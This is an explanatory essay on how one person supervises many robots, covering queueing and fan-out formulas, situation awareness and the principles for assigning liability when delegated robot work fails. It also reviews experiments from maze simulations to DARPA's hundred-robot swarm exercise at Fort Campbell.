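# Who bears the cost when robot teams fail, and how to preserve the judgement of the people who supervise them

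## Delegating work to many robots: the terms and the two questions

In multi-robot supervision, one person oversees several robots at once, and the robots do most of their work without step-by-step commands. Operators of driverless taxis, delivery drones, drone light shows, rescue robots and armed drones use or are testing some form of it. It lets a few people do work that would otherwise need many, and it can put machines where people would be slow, expensive or in danger. It also raises two questions: who should bear the cost when the delegated work goes wrong, and whether to design such systems to help supervisors understand what the robots are doing or to let each supervisor cover as many robots as possible.

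### From one robot to forty

A person operating one delivery drone could steer it by hand for the whole flight. Under supervisory control, she instead sets the goal and intervenes occasionally, while automation does the continuous work of flying. *GURU* (2026), which evaluates a system for running teams of uncrewed aircraft, describes the human's remaining work as stating the mission's intent and limits, handling exceptions and authorising actions. The person who does this is the supervisor, and the operating company is the firm or agency that deploys the robots and employs or contracts her. With a single drone, she can still watch nearly everything. If the drone hesitates above a garden, she sees it happen and can probably see the cause, such as a washing line.

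If the same supervisor is given forty drones, the control ratio, which is the number of robots per supervisor in a deployed system, rises from one to forty, and an hour of her time, divided equally, comes to ninety seconds per drone. She cannot use even that in full, because she has to move between drones. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites earlier work by Wang and colleagues on how switching between tasks increases errors and delays. The display can add to the difficulty. Many interfaces split the picture into camera feeds, telemetry panels and flat maps, according to *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for drone fleets. The supervisor has to combine these in her head and rotate each view to match the way the drone is facing.

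Since she cannot watch forty drones, she waits for one of them to request help, and other requests can arrive while she is busy. Suppose each drone needs help once every two hours and each problem takes her two minutes on average. That gives her forty minutes of work an hour. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, where requests arrive at random and handling times vary widely around the average, a drone still waits about four minutes for her. If each drone needs help every ninety minutes instead, the wait rises to about sixteen minutes. At one request per drone per hour, she has eighty minutes of work every hour, and the queue never clears. These estimates also assume that the drones get into trouble independently. A storm or a lost network link can stop all forty within a minute, and then the last drone in line waits well over an hour.

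The supervisor can at least choose the order in which she answers requests. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), which studies one human answering questions from many software agents, models this as a scheduling problem with a single server. If every missing answer has to come from the human, each takes the same time and the agents have no other work to do, the best policy is to answer the most important question first. A supervisor of robots can follow this policy only if she knows which request matters most, and she can't tell that from forty identical amber icons. Software can do some of the sorting. Fleet-DAgger, a method that *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026) reviews, directs human attention first to robots that have failed, are uncertain or face higher risks, but the supervisor then depends on the software's estimate of risk.

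The maximum number of robots per supervisor is therefore partly a choice. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) compared ways for remote operators to help automated vehicles through road works and found that operators could handle several simultaneous requests, within limits. Those limits depended less on the operators than on how long a vehicle can go without attention (its neglect time) and how many missed requests are acceptable. The participants were alert and rested, so the results are weak evidence of how operators would perform in the sixth hour of a shift. Researchers also try to estimate the fan-out, the largest number of robots one person can supervise effectively, from how long robots run unaided and how long each intervention takes.

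With forty drones, the supervisor sees summaries of events instead of seeing them as she saw the washing line. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drones in disaster response, points out that software has already filtered, fused, scored and prioritised what reaches her screen. Someone decided in advance what counts as an alert and which doubts to leave out. This matters most in a swarm, a team whose behaviour arises largely from simple local rules that each robot follows. In a multi-robot team that takes individual orders, a supervisor can compare what a robot did with what she told it to do. She has no such order to check against in a swarm, and if the whole group drifted east, the cause may be thousands of small adjustments between neighbours.

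### What the supervisor can know

Human-factors researchers call what has changed for her a loss of situation awareness. Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, now the standard one, divides situation awareness into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending their meaning, and projecting their state into the near future. The definition is also used well outside aviation and robotics. *‘Situation awareness’ in midwifery practice*, a scoping review, found that every primary study it covered applied Endsley's definition, explicitly or implicitly.

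A supervisor of many robots can easily reach one level without the next. Suppose one delivery drone stops in mid-air. Perception is noticing that it has stopped. Comprehension is understanding that a crane now blocks its route. Projection is expecting six more drones on the same route to stop within ten minutes, and rerouting them. A dashboard with a good alarm secures perception at almost any control ratio. It helps much less with comprehension and projection, which let a person prevent problems instead of reacting to them. When people ask whether a supervisor understands her robots, they usually mean whether she knows what the robots are doing, why, and what will probably happen next. From here on, "comprehension" covers all three levels.

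The evidence that supervising more robots erodes situation awareness is fairly consistent, though the measures are rough. Wong and Seet, whose work is reviewed in *Networked Humanoid Intelligence*, showed that supervising more robots increases workload and can reduce situation awareness. They also showed that greater automation may encourage complacency, which is a problem because automation is the usual remedy for the effects of supervising more robots. Loss of awareness is also hard to detect. Ali and colleagues, in the same review, used eye tracking and task behaviour to judge whether a supervisor's awareness was high or low, and were right 74% of the time in a simulation with two robots. Participants' records of their own gaze in *Attune* (2026) indicate that people also differ in what draws their eye, so a display that works for one supervisor may fail another.

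### What failure costs, and who is responsible

A delegation failure is harm or loss that occurs because someone gave robots a task under conditions that the robots or their supervisor could not handle. It causes different kinds of cost, and what happens when a court, regulator or insurer tries to shift a cost to someone else depends on its kind.

| Kind of cost | Who feels it first | What a rule can do about it |
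|---|---|---|
| Injury or death | The victim and the victim's family | Compensate; nothing moves the injury itself |
| Money | Owners of damaged property, customers, the operating company | Shift nearly all of it, through damages or insurance |
| Delay to third parties | Drivers, passengers, neighbours | Little in practice, since each loss is too small to claim |
| Public labour | Police, fire crews and the taxpayers behind them | Charge the operating company a fee |
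| Blame | Often the person nearest the robots | Direct it, through investigation and trial; no insurer can carry it |
| Psychological harm | Victims, witnesses, supervisors | Pay for care and limit exposure |

Public labour is easy to overlook because nobody bills for it. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) reports that when automated vehicles stall and cannot recover, first responders have had to summon remote help or disable the self-driving functions by hand, which takes them away from more urgent work. Psychological harm is also easy to overlook, because operators seem protected by their distance. Longo cites research suggesting that remote drone operators can suffer such harm despite that distance, and describes operators who feel they have failed morally even where they broke no procedure and no one holds them responsible.

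"Responsible" also has several meanings, and arguments about robots often slide between them. In an example from Custers, Lahmann and Scott (2025), *From liability gaps to liability overlaps*, a self-learning drone swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft, crashes, and wounds a person on the ground. Many people may be causally responsible, because the term covers anyone whose act or omission helped to bring this about, including those who built and launched the drone. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* treats causal responsibility as apparently necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. The drone example shows why it is not sufficient, since the makers helped to cause the injury even though the drone did the right thing. Moral responsibility, in the sense of being a fair target for blame, also requires conditions such as knowledge of the danger and a real chance to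 avert it.

Legal responsibility has its own rules. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm, and it can arise with or without fault. Custers and colleagues note that an employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake without having made one itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, add that strict liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, whereas criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. The law can therefore make the operating company pay for the falling drone without convicting anyone.

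Answerability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to those it affected. Compensation does not fulfil this duty, because the wounded person may be paid in full and never learn why the drone came down where it did or who judged that route acceptable. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* summarises a classification by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci in which a complex system can weaken culpability and accountability separately. If the system is opaque, a company may be clearly liable and still unable to explain what happened.

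### Five principles for deciding who should pay

The oldest and most familiar principle is fault, which holds that whoever acted carelessly or meant harm should bear the cost. People can usually control their own conduct, so the rule seems fair to them and gives them a reason to take care. It works badly for the drone that swerved, because the supervisor could not influence the manoeuvre and the manufacturer can reply that the drone did what it should have done. Under a pure fault rule, the wounded person therefore bears the loss. Fault also requires proof, and when many firms supply the parts, software and maps of one fleet, the victim may be unable to show whose carelessness caused the harm.

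A second approach bases responsibility on control rather than carelessness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a work about software agents that takes the idea from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, holds that responsibility should match a person's ability and authority to affect the outcome. The test is whether the person had the authority to halt the action, access to the relevant state of the system, the tools to change it and time to intervene. A supervisor with a stop button and a nine-minute queue lacks the time. The principle protects such supervisors from being held responsible for what they could not prevent. But many people share control of a robot fleet and none has all of it, so a rule that bases responsibility on control favours those who can describe their own control as slight. According to *When Stopping Fails*, for instance, lawmakers have heard that remote operators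 of automated vehicles only advise the system and do not "control, steer, or drive". That may be accurate about the remote operators, but it does not establish who does control the vehicle.

Even if nobody was careless and nobody could have foreseen the harm, the cost can be assigned to those who profit from the robots. The reason for this rule, called the benefit principle, is that people who profit from an activity should not leave strangers to bear its losses. Custers and colleagues see a growing use for the principle with highly autonomous machines, because it applies even when nobody could have predicted what the machine would do, though they acknowledge that legal codes seldom state it explicitly. It is harder to apply when many people benefit. Drone delivery benefits the operating company, the customer, the shop and perhaps even the injured pedestrian, who may also use the service.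 The principle offers no obvious way to divide the cost among them, and it does not depend on which of them could make the next flight safer.

Consent is a reason to leave a cost with the person it fell on. An old legal maxim holds that a willing person suffers no wrong, and it makes some sense, because a test engineer who knows the odds, wants the job and accepts the pay has less of a complaint than a passer-by. People in a street or a park have not agreed to the machines above them and cannot easily avoid them. Spectators at a drone show chose to come, but they presumably assumed that the organisers had kept the drones away from the seats. A supervisor's consent is also doubtful if she needs the work and nobody has told her how often her queue overflows. Even someone who accepts an ordinary risk has not thereby accepted someone else's negligence.

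The fifth principle comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should aim to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. One way to do that is to place the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party able to prevent the harm at least expense. Suppose falling drones are expected to cause $100,000 of harm a year in some district. The manufacturer could prevent it by fitting parachutes for $30,000, the operating company by hiring more supervisors for $80,000, and the residents only by staying out of their own parks, which would cost them far more than either. If the law makes the manufacturer pay for injuries, the manufacturer will fit the parachutes without being ordered to. Custers and colleagues similarly base strict liability on prevention, because a manufacturer that builds in no safety measures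 may be the only party that could have averted the harm.

Calabresi's principle is the most useful of the five for designing a rule in advance, but it can also give the harshest results. If parachutes cost $150,000 and the extra supervisors $120,000, every precaution costs more than the $100,000 of harm it would prevent. The manufacturer will then leave the parachutes off and pay for the injuries, which is the right result under the theory. If keeping out of the park were the cheapest precaution, the loss would fall on the people the drones hit. The calculation also needs figures that may not exist for a new technology, and the parties with the best figures have an interest in what those figures show. Most actual rules combine the principles. For the drone that swerved, benefit and prevention both favour placing the loss on the companies rather than on the person on the ground, who consented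 to nothing. That agreement is a better reason for a rule than any one principle alone.

### When responsibility goes missing or lands on the wrong person

A responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no human can fairly be blamed for it. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn from experience, whose makers no longer determine how they will behave. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist, and *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* lists several who challenge or deny them.

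The absence of a culprit does not by itself show that something is wrong. Custers and colleagues compare the victim of a falling drone with a person struck by lightning. Nobody compensates the lightning victim, and most people would agree that nobody should. The drone is different because people chose to launch it. Custers and colleagues therefore reserve "liability gap" for cases in which legal liability does not match moral responsibility. By that definition, there can be a gap even when somebody pays, if the law holds the wrong person liable.

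A moral crumple zone, a term Elish (2019) coined in *Moral Crumple Zones*, is a human position that absorbs the blame for a system over which its holder had little control. Just as a car's crumple zone protects the driver, the nearest human operator protects the technological system by taking the blame. Elish drew the idea from accidents in older kinds of automation, but a supervisor of forty robots seems likely to be blamed in the same way, since the shift log lists her name and not the designers'. Blaming her can also conceal a responsibility gap, because few people keep looking for a better answer once she has taken the blame.

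Meaningful human control is meant to prevent both problems at the design stage. It requires that a system respond to human reasons and that its actions trace back to a person who understands it. The phrase comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. It includes the word "meaningful" because, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* observes, adding a human guarantees little when the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

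Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven break the requirement into two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. A drone that meets this condition lands if the spot is clear but aborts the landing if a child runs onto it, because the people who deployed it would want it to stop. The reasons need not be the supervisor's own; those of designers or legislators may count.

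Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold that person to account for its effects. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the engineers know the robots' limits but don't consider themselves responsible for how the robots are used, while the supervisor accepts responsibility but overrates the robots, the condition fails even if everyone means well. Meeting both conditions does not make a system good, since a commander can have full control, in this sense, of an unlawful attack.

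### Comprehension or coverage

Critics of automation sometimes underrate the case for high control ratios. If a supervisor costs $40 an hour, supervision adds $4 to each robot-hour at a ratio of ten and $1 at a ratio of forty. Savings of that size can determine whether a rural clinic gets drone deliveries, or whether a search team covers a valley before dark. *Human-Swarm Partnerships*, a systematic review of 55 articles by Steane, Oakes and colleagues, lists two practical advantages of swarms over single robots: they cover large areas more efficiently, and people can add or remove individual robots with little effect on the rest. Human intervention also does not always help. In search and rescue research by Robinson and colleagues, described in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, supervisors sometimes helped, for example by redirecting robots to cover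 the ground better, and at other times did harm or were not needed.

Saving that $3 also cuts the supervisor's time per robot-hour from six minutes to ninety seconds. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what she would have done with the other four and a half minutes. She might have done nothing with them on a quiet day, but on a bad day she might have noticed that three seemingly unrelated alerts had one cause. Understanding the situation takes attention, which requires staff, training and sometimes a slower pace of work. The operating company pays for these every day to prepare for an event that may never come. Steane and colleagues conclude that control is meaningful only if humans keep full awareness of decisions and a comprehensive understanding of the context, but they found very little guidance on how to design for that.

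Better interfaces can soften the trade-off. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people monitored automated ground and aerial vehicles under hazard conditions. Touch signals, with or without visual ones, improved their situation awareness compared with visual signals alone, and did not increase their workload. Participants rated their own awareness, and people can feel well informed while missing something important, but the result counts against the assumption that understanding must always require extra effort. It does not show that a better signal makes up for a fourfold rise in the number of robots.

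A society's answer to the question about cost will also affect the design. If an operating company keeps the savings from a high control ratio while fire crews do the rescue work and the supervisor takes the blame, it has a strong incentive to raise the ratio further. If it has to pay for those failures itself, extra supervisors and better displays may save it money. Even then, it will add supervisors only until the next one would cost more than the claims she would prevent. A duty to explain what happened may require more understanding of the robots than that level of staffing provides, since someone must have understood them well enough to explain it.

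## How many robots one person can supervise: the fan-out studies and DARPA's swarm trials

An operating company that wants to raise its control ratio needs to know how many robots one person can supervise. Researchers have tried to calculate this limit, called the fan-out, since the early 2000s. The simplest calculation uses only a robot's neglect time and its interaction time, which is how long the supervisor must attend to the robot to restore its performance.

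Take a robot that runs for 90 seconds by itself and then needs 10 seconds of attention. While it runs, the supervisor can spend 10 seconds on each of nine other robots. When she finishes with the ninth, the first needs her again, so she can keep ten robots going. In general:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The extra 1 in the formula is the robot the supervisor has just left. *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (Olsen and Goodrich, 2003) proposed this way of measuring how much of a person's attention a robot demands. The formula assumes that robots need help one after another, at regular intervals, and that the supervisor always knows which one is next. But robots can all need help at once, as the staff supporting San Francisco's robotaxis found in the blackout of December 2025.

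Cummings and Mitchell therefore added waiting time to the formula, in work that Crandall and Cummings (2007) describe in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*. A robot may wait in a queue, because the supervisor knows that it needs her but is busy with another. It may also wait because she has lost track of the situation and doesn't know that it needs her. Both delays go into the bottom of the fraction:

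fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each robot in the example spends 5 seconds in the queue, the fan-out drops from ten to seven (90 ÷ 15, plus 1). If each also loses 15 seconds because the supervisor has not noticed its trouble, the fan-out drops to four (90 ÷ 30, plus 1).

This standard is strict because the formula counts the time a robot waits unnoticed as if it took up the supervisor's time. If each of four robots spends 30 seconds of every 120 either idle or being directed by her, on average three are working at any moment and one is not. An operating company willing to leave several robots idle could assign her more than four.

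Even so, the example complicates the choice between comprehension and coverage, because lost comprehension already lowers the number of robots she can usefully cover. Suppose a richer display lengthened each interaction by 5 seconds but let her notice every stopped robot at once. The fan-out would rise from four to five and a half, so she could cover more robots despite the longer interactions. But a failure of understanding lowers the calculated fan-out only if it leaves a robot waiting. If a delivery drone flies smoothly to the wrong house, its flight counts as neglect time unless somebody has defined a wrong delivery as a failure.

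### Counting robots in a maze

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) reports the first of the experiments discussed here. It calculates fan-out by dividing a robot's activity time, meaning how long it makes progress after a command, by the interaction time. If a robot keeps working while the supervisor attends to it, its activity time is the neglect time plus the interaction time, and the equation is the same as the one above. If it stands still during the interaction, the equation loses the extra 1, and the example gives nine robots instead of ten. A car moves the whole time its driver steers it but can hardly be left alone, so its fan-out is about one. A factory robot that takes a day to set up and then runs for months has a very high fan-out.

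Olsen and Wood divided interaction time into choosing which robot to attend to, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution and entering the command. Choosing takes longer when there are more robots to check, and recalling takes longer when the robots' situations differ more. Interaction time therefore tends to grow with team size, so a figure measured with three robots may be too low for thirty.

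Thinking time can't be measured directly, so Olsen and Wood estimated it indirectly. They gave each participant 18 simulated robots, more than they expected anyone to use, and measured the average number moving while the participant searched a maze for ten targets. The simplest of the three kinds of robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle, the second could bounce off obstacles, and the third planned a route through the area within its sensor range. Some of the early paid volunteers didn't try very hard, so the researchers switched to races among eight people with cash prizes.

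With obstacles covering 35% of the maze, participants kept an average of 1.46 of the simplest robots moving, 2.94 of the second kind and 5.11 of the route planners. With 22% obstacles, they kept 9.09 planners moving. The estimated effort per interaction did not differ significantly between the three kinds of robot, as the equation predicts when everyone uses the same controls. A smaller display, which forced people to scroll, cut the number of moving planners from 5.11 to 3.97. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, their fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, so participants could not keep even one moving all the time.

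The same method produced fan-out figures from under one to over nine, depending on the robot, the terrain and the screen. Saying that "one person can supervise ten robots" means little unless you specify all three. The figures also measure movement. That was a fair sign of progress in Olsen and Wood's maze, where the simulated robots never crashed and any robot that moved was getting nearer to its goal, but it would not be on a street.

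### Eight robots, four of them at work

Crandall and Cummings asked twelve people to run teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots in eight-minute sessions. The robots had to fetch objects from an unmapped maze. The participant had to help with each pick-up by finding a named city on a map of the United States, which stood in for identifying something in a video image. When time ran out, the maze "blew up", destroying any robots still inside. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots lost.

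Pairs of robots brought out just under eight objects per session. Larger teams brought out more, up to about eleven with six robots, but teams of eight did no better than teams of six. The larger teams also reached objects deeper in the maze, though depth did not count toward the score. But participants with six or eight robots lost more robots than those with two or four, and Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six.

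*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), their conference paper on the same experiment, gives the average times behind these results. The last two columns of the table can be calculated from the first four.

| Robots in team | Interaction time (s) | Neglect time (s) | Waiting time (s) | Share of time a robot waited | Robots at work, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
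| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 18% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 33% | 2.7 |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 43% | 3.4 |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 50% | 4.0 |

When the team grew from two robots to eight, the number of working robots rose by only about two and a half. With eight robots, participants spent about 93% of the session on interactions, so they had almost no time to look at the whole team. They also became worse at choosing which robot to attend to. Crandall and Cummings used a simulation to estimate the best choice at each point, and participants made that choice less often as the team grew.

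The researchers recorded only how long a robot stood at its goal before someone came, so the waiting times combine the two causes of delay. The cause doesn't affect the score, but it matters a great deal when assigning blame. A supervisor who knows that a robot needs help but can't reach it has a staffing problem that she could report to her employer. If she doesn't know that the robot needs help, she has no reason to complain and may finish the shift believing that it went well.

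Neither formula predicted the best team size reliably. With the times in the table, the simple version gives between 2.2 and 4.3 robots, depending on which team's times are used. The version with waiting time is more consistent but gives only 1.6 to 1.8, well below the four to six that worked best. Part of the problem is that neglect time more than doubled between the smallest and largest teams, although the robots had not improved. People with two robots had time to spare and used it to correct routes that looked odd, which cut the neglect time short, while people with eight mostly left each robot alone until it reached its goal.

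### Why the estimates go wrong

Olsen and Wood had already run into a form of this problem. They first tried to measure neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. This produced much higher figures than real use did. On the videotapes, users turned robots away from dead ends well before the robots reached them, and set short, safe goals because they did not trust the robots with longer ones.

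Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Fan-Out Revisited* that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can run unaided with how long its supervisor thinks it can. The robot's actual time sets an upper limit on fan-out, and the less accurate the supervisor's estimate, the further the real number falls below that limit. In the running example, a supervisor who trusts the robots to run unaided for only 40 of their 90 seconds can cover five instead of ten. If she trusts them for 140 seconds, each robot may stand idle for 50 before she returns.

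*Fan-Out Revisited* reports that the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out in its own experiment. Crandall and Cummings mostly found the opposite. Both results can be right, because measured neglect time depends on both the robot's abilities and the supervisor's behaviour, so a model that uses it can err in either direction. The estimate will be too high if the measurement mainly reflects what the robot can do, since it then leaves out the supervisor's caution, and too low if the measurement comes from a small team whose supervisor kept interfering. An operating company should avoid relying on any single formula and be most wary of a figure based on the robots' specifications alone.

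Perkins's correction also gives another reason to include comprehension in the calculation, because the supervisor has to know what a robot can handle to leave it alone for the right length of time. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, a dissertation based on three experiments, Perkins (2025) found that the match between a robot's ability and how the supervisor distributed her attention determined the scale of a team, and that the robot's autonomy alone did not. The dissertation also covers supervisors who command robots in groups. Large teams require this, but it gives the supervisor a poorer view of individual robots and less ability to direct them.

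### Leaving the supervisor some time

Whetten, Goodrich and Guo (2010), in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, questioned whether anyone should aim for the maximum number of robots one person can supervise. They recruited 48 people, of whom 16 worked alone and 32 worked in pairs, many of which were married couples. In one version of the task, participants used six simulated robots to find bombs inside buildings. In the harder version, they also had eight robots that cleared mines outdoors. Meanwhile, a "commander" sent questions about the surroundings to a chat window every 12 or 13 seconds, mixed with irrelevant messages.

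People in pairs each kept over a third fewer robots active than people working alone (2.19 against 3.47 in the bomb task). They were also under less strain. In the harder version, each person in a pair answered 42% more of the commander's questions and reported 27% less time pressure. Three quarters of the people working alone felt at least somewhat unsuccessful, while nearly 69% of those in pairs rated their work satisfactory or better.

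Whetten and colleagues are generous to the pairs in concluding that lower fan-out did not hurt performance. A pair found about seven bombs against five for one person, but only about 30 mines against 28, so paying a second person added very little mine clearance. The researchers blame the task, because most of the mines lay near building entrances, and once those were cleared, the rest were harder to find and less important. Even so, the second salary is still an expense. The second person did add attention to questions about the surroundings. The researchers used these questions to gauge workload, but answering them also requires some knowledge of what is going on, and none of the other fan-out experiments described here comes as close to testing that.

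They then simulated supervisors as well as robots to find out what spare time might be worth. Each simulated supervisor could manage at most ten robots, with the same proportions of neglect and interaction as in the running example. The team did best when she used only half of that capacity, because she could return to a robot before its performance had fallen to the minimum. Two supervisors with five robots each outperformed one with ten, even after a 20% deduction for the effort of communicating. The 50% figure comes from a simulation without human participants and, as Whetten and colleagues acknowledge, depends on the model's assumptions. The mechanism seems sound, however, because a supervisor at her maximum only has time to rescue robots, not to improve what they are doing.

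### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

Experiments with six or eight robots provide little evidence about swarms, in which the supervisor gives orders to groups and software distributes the work. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested such swarms in its OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which held six field exercises at urban training sites. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the last exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answered the title's question with an emphatic yes. They work for two of the organisations that built the swarm. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a second OFFSET system, whose developers went to the same exercise to find out whether a single operator could command more than 150 vehicles.

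The robots were small and fairly cheap, from about $750 for the simplest drone to $3,900 for the most expensive. On the main days of data collection there were 81 to 93 real drones and ground vehicles, and 30 to 125 simulated ones that looked the same to the supervisor apart from a marking. Their mission was to search a mock town, gather intelligence, and find and secure an important target. Printed tags represented civilians, hostile fighters, explosives and clues. Some tags could put a robot out of action, which then had to withdraw until a "medic" revived it.

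Adams and colleagues report that two people took turns as the supervisor, whom the team called the swarm commander. The commander sat in a cold cinder-block room with no view of the town and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the site as a model on a table, with symbols for the robots and for whatever they had found. The positions were approximate because of GPS error, and robots lost contact whenever something blocked their line of sight to the base station.

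Before each mission, the team wrote a plan and tested it in simulation. The supervisor loaded the plan and decided when to start each phase, such as when to switch from gathering information to going after the target. As reports came in, the supervisor could order further "tactics", such as surveying a building or exploring its interior, and could stop robots or call them back. For most of these orders, the supervisor could choose particular robots or let a program called the dispatcher pick suitable ones nearby. The robots planned their own routes and avoided obstacles, and drones with low batteries could hand over their tasks to fresh ones.

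Those are real decisions, and some were difficult, but they were about places and timing and were made for groups. When a robot's camera read a tag, software looked up the tag's number in a table and triggered the response listed there. The supervisor therefore never had to judge whether a blurred figure in a doorway was a fighter or a child.

Only one person commanded the swarm, but others helped to run it. Members of the team operated the dispatcher, watched for danger in the field and swapped drone batteries, which lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Someone walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive drones that had "died". The researcher collecting the data also passed on radio messages. An operating company that reported a hundred robots per supervisor would be leaving out most of the people it paid to run them.

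### What the workload score contained

The researchers estimated workload with an algorithm that combines cognitive, auditory, speech, physical and visual components. The supervisor wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded how much and how fast they spoke. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks converted these readings into a score, and 60 or above counted as overload. The networks came from an earlier laboratory study in which people supervised a simulated aircraft.

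Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% reached the overload threshold. The algorithm produced an estimate every five seconds, so workload was at or above the threshold for about 33 minutes out of about 17 hours. Yet the paper's abstract says that workload crossed the threshold "frequently". Adams explained in a statement published by Mobility Engineering Technology (*One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*) that the overloads came often but lasted only a few minutes each. If they lasted three minutes on average, there were about eleven of them. The average over 17 hours is reassuring about fatigue but less so about safety, since the few overloaded minutes could easily be the ones in which many robots were in trouble at once.

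The score also lacks a measurement of visual workload, although the job consisted largely of looking at a crowded virtual scene for up to three and a half hours. The supervisor's eye tracker would not fit under the headset, so Adams and colleagues substituted the average from a model of the earlier aircraft task. The visual component therefore stayed the same whether the scene held five active robots or ninety. The noise meter also failed on every shift. On the five shifts where it worked part of the time, it gave good readings for 21.9% of the data, and the researchers filled in the rest with random values around the average. They argue that all the components are unlikely to have peaked together, which is reasonable, but such substitutes will tend to smooth out the peaks that an overload measure is meant to detect.

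The supervisors rated their own workload about every ten minutes, and their ratings were consistent with the sensor readings. Across the seven shifts from 11 to 14 November that have ratings, the averages ranged from 22 to 37 out of 100. However, both supervisors had helped to develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for three to eight hours a week. A person hired to supervise delivery drones would have a few weeks of training at most, and the study does not estimate how well they would do.

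### When the number of robots keeps changing

At Fort Campbell the number of usable robots rose and fell constantly as batteries ran down and tags knocked out many drones. A single figure for swarm size doesn't show this variation. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) studied how such changes affect the person watching. Across two online studies, a total of 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the participant had to name its colour and then rate the workload from 1 to 7.

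After a small drop in the number of drones, people tended to report at least as much workload as when the number had been at that lower level throughout. Part of the earlier strain seemed to persist. After a small rise, they tended to report no more workload than when the number had been at the higher level throughout. These effects faded with larger changes, and Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change makes people start afresh.

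Small changes had little effect on accuracy, but when the swarm grew by eight drones at once, people identified the missing drone less often than when the number stayed the same. So small changes altered how hard the task felt without clearly altering how well people did it, and large changes did the reverse. The samples were small, the effects were modest, and software would normally do the job of spotting a missing drone. Even in this very simple task, though, a company that relied on workload ratings would have missed the drop in accuracy. Hunt and colleagues suggest using small increases to ease people in and larger changes to clear the leftover strain, but their accuracy results are a reason for caution if the larger change is an increase.

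### From tolerable workload to responsibility

Oregon State University announced the Fort Campbell results under the title *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*. In the announcement, Adams says delivery drones make business sense at scale but will require "a single person to be responsible". Being responsible for a fleet may just mean being in charge of it, and the study does show that one well-prepared person can be in charge of a hundred robots. But a workload score alone doesn't establish whether that person understood enough to answer for what the robots did.

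The first step is from workload to performance. Adams and colleagues report that the supervisors completed their missions, often under difficult conditions, and there is no reason to doubt it. Completing a mission is evidence that the whole arrangement worked, including the plan, the dispatcher and the people in the field, but it is weaker evidence about any one part.

Comprehension doesn't follow from this, because a problem that the supervisor hasn't noticed adds nothing to her workload. In the running example, the robot loses 15 seconds because of her poor awareness, and she feels no strain during that time. Her heart rate may be low because she has the swarm under control, or because a tidy display has hidden what is going wrong. The measures that Adams and colleagues list cover workload, stress and fatigue, and none of them can distinguish these two cases. The supervisors did choose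 the right moment to start each phase, which suggests that they understood the mission at the level of phases and buildings, but they may still have known little about why a given drone was where it was.

The best-known test of a supervisor's awareness is Endsley's SAGAT, in which the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens and asks the participant what is happening and what will happen next. This would be much harder to do with ninety real drones flying over a town, and Crandall and Cummings noted in 2007 that nobody had settled how to measure awareness objectively without intruding on the work. Workload is easier to record in the field, which is probably why researchers so often use it as a proxy for understanding. A workable compromise would be to give one group of robots a plausible but wrong instruction during an exercise, and see whether the supervisor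 notices and can say what went wrong. In some experiments with firefighting robots, researchers have gone further and tried to measure human control itself.

Under the tracing condition for meaningful human control, a supervisor is responsible only if she understands the system well and is aware that she is accountable. The two supervisors at Fort Campbell were unusually well placed to understand what the system could do, because they had helped to write the software. An operating company that hired someone else would lose that advantage. Under the control principle, a supervisor would also be excused when a robot was out of contact behind a building, because the robot could not receive her orders, however well she understood it.

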